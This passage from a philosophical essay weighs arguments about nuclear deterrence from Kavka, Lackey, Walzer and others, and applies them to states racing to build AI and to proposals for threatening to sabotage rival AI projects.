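He admits that this has strange results. A leader who was both rational and good could not form the intention, since he would know that when the time came he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. To protect his people, he might have to become a worse man or give control of the weapons to one. Critics who accept the fourth step will say that these results show what is wrong with the policy. They can add that a state can't maintain the intention without some risk of carrying it out.

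Kavka took up that risk in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), where he defends deterrence as a form of self-defence. He starts from two principles that most people find plausible. One forbids threatening large numbers of innocent people and putting them at risk of death. The other allows a nation to do whatever it reasonably believes is necessary to defend itself. Nuclear deterrence shows that they can't both be true as they stand. Kavka therefore limits both, so that a nation may put innocent people at risk to defend itself if the risk is not disproportionate. He thinks the risk to Soviet civilians may pass this test, given what deterrence prevents.

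The theologian Paul Ramsey had made the best-known objection to such a view in the 1960s. He imagined that everybody drove safely over a holiday weekend because each car had a baby tied to its front bumper. Even if no baby was hurt, that would be a wicked way to prevent accidents. Michael Walzer answered in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Soviet citizens, unlike the babies, could live ordinary lives under the threat. He still thought the threat immoral, and defended it only as a necessity in an emergency that never ended. His answer weakens the comparison, but it doesn't explain why the civilians' interests should count for so little that others may hold them hostage.

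### Lackey on expected deaths

Douglas Lackey's *Missiles and Morals* (1982) reached the same practical conclusion as Finnis, Boyle and Grisez through the kind of calculation they rejected. Lackey compared three American policies: seeking nuclear superiority, keeping just enough weapons to retaliate, and giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally. He judged them as a utilitarian, so a Soviet death counted the same as an American one, and a death America caused counted the same as one it failed to prevent.

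Disarmament makes a Soviet nuclear strike on America more likely, because America can't retaliate. But it rules out an all-out nuclear war between the two countries, which would kill far more people than a one-sided strike. Lackey thought the extra likelihood of a strike was too small to outweigh this difference in deaths, so disarmament would cause the least expected harm.

Invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose that deterrence carries a 2% chance of a war that kills 100 million people on each side, and that disarmament carries a 5% chance of a strike that kills 50 million Americans. Deterrence then leads to 4 million expected deaths and disarmament to 2.5 million. If the chance of a strike is instead 10%, disarmament leads to 5 million expected deaths, and deterrence leads to fewer. But half the expected deaths under deterrence are those of Soviet citizens whom America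 would kill. Anyone who gives deaths the state causes more than one and a half times the weight of deaths it allows should still prefer disarmament. Lackey didn't need this extra weight, but it would have strengthened his conclusion.

Kavka replied in 1983 that Lackey had underestimated the danger of attack or blackmail once America had disarmed. Nobody had the data to settle this. For such cases, Kavka proposed a rule he called disaster avoidance. When two possible disasters are both extremely bad, and we can't put numbers on them but know which is less likely, it can be rational to choose the policy that risks the less likely one. He thought nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament. An opponent could accept the rule but argue that nuclear war was the more likely disaster, or object that the rule gives too little weight to how much worse nuclear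 war would be.

### From bombs to AI

Nuclear deterrence depends on a conditional intention to kill, whereas officials who race to build AI usually foresee that people may die but don't intend it. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's main argument against deterrence therefore doesn't apply to them, though it would apply to a state that built AI to threaten a rival's hospitals. Kavka's paradox doesn't help officials defend racing, because a deterrent threat that is believed can protect people without being carried out, but a state that races gets no protection from the dangerous system until it builds it.

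Finnis, Boyle and Grisez also hold that accepting harm one foresees but does not intend can be unfair, and they test this by the Golden Rule. An American official could ask whether he would accept it if China exposed Americans to a similar danger for the sake of Chinese security. The test applies to AI as well, and the question is hard for an official who complains that China has no guardrails.

The proposal that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects would make deterrence part of AI policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare it with nuclear deterrence and call it "mutual assured AI malfunction". Because the threat is aimed at computers, it need not involve an intention to kill civilians, and in that respect it is easier to defend than a threat against cities. It would be harder to defend if a data centre shared its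 power supply with a hospital.

Accidents are another difference between bombs and AI, though a smaller one than it seems. A bomb in storage rarely hurts anyone, while an AI system could cause harm during testing, as the breach of the Australian health portal suggests on a small scale. But bomb tests have also killed people. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave. Fallout reached people on other islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The United States clearly did this harm, though it did not intend to.

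Galison and Bernstein report that in 1942 Teller's first equations suggested a hydrogen bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust, but better calculations then indicated that it would not. Toby Ord, who ranks AI among the greatest threats to humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), contrasts the correct wartime calculation that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere with the incorrect calculation for the 1954 test. Scientists at AI laboratories, by contrast, have no established theory from which to calculate what a new system will do.

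Lackey's method carries over easily to AI because it doesn't depend on intentions, but his conclusion may not. An all-out nuclear war takes two armed sides, so one country can rule it out by disarming. But a single careless developer could cause an AI catastrophe, so if one state holds back, its rival's programme can still kill people everywhere, including citizens of the state that held back. Unilateral restraint therefore prevents less harm than unilateral disarmament did on Lackey's account, which makes agreements between states, or a state's influence on its rival, more important.

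Kavka's defence of imposing risk in self-defence gives a racing state only limited support. Soviet civilians lived under a government that threatened the West, and a defender of deterrence might think this affected what the West was allowed to do to them. A nurse in Kenya has no such connection with either side in AI. Nuclear war would have harmed neutral countries too, so Kavka's limit on disproportionate risk already had to cover them. With AI, whether the risk is permissible depends mostly on that limit. Disaster avoidance favours racing if a rival's attack is more likely than an accident, as in the earlier invented example, but not clearly if the accident could kill everyone and the attack could not.

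Haydn Belfield drew a different lesson for AI from nuclear history in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). Scientists on the wartime Manhattan Project feared a German bomb when the German programme was making little progress, and Americans in the late 1950s feared a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. The hydrogen bomb is a partial counterexample, since the Soviets were building one. Even then, American officials may have overestimated how close the Soviets were. A 1952 memorandum in State Department files assumed that they might be as far along as the United States. The United States turned out to be about three years ahead in building a two-stage bomb.
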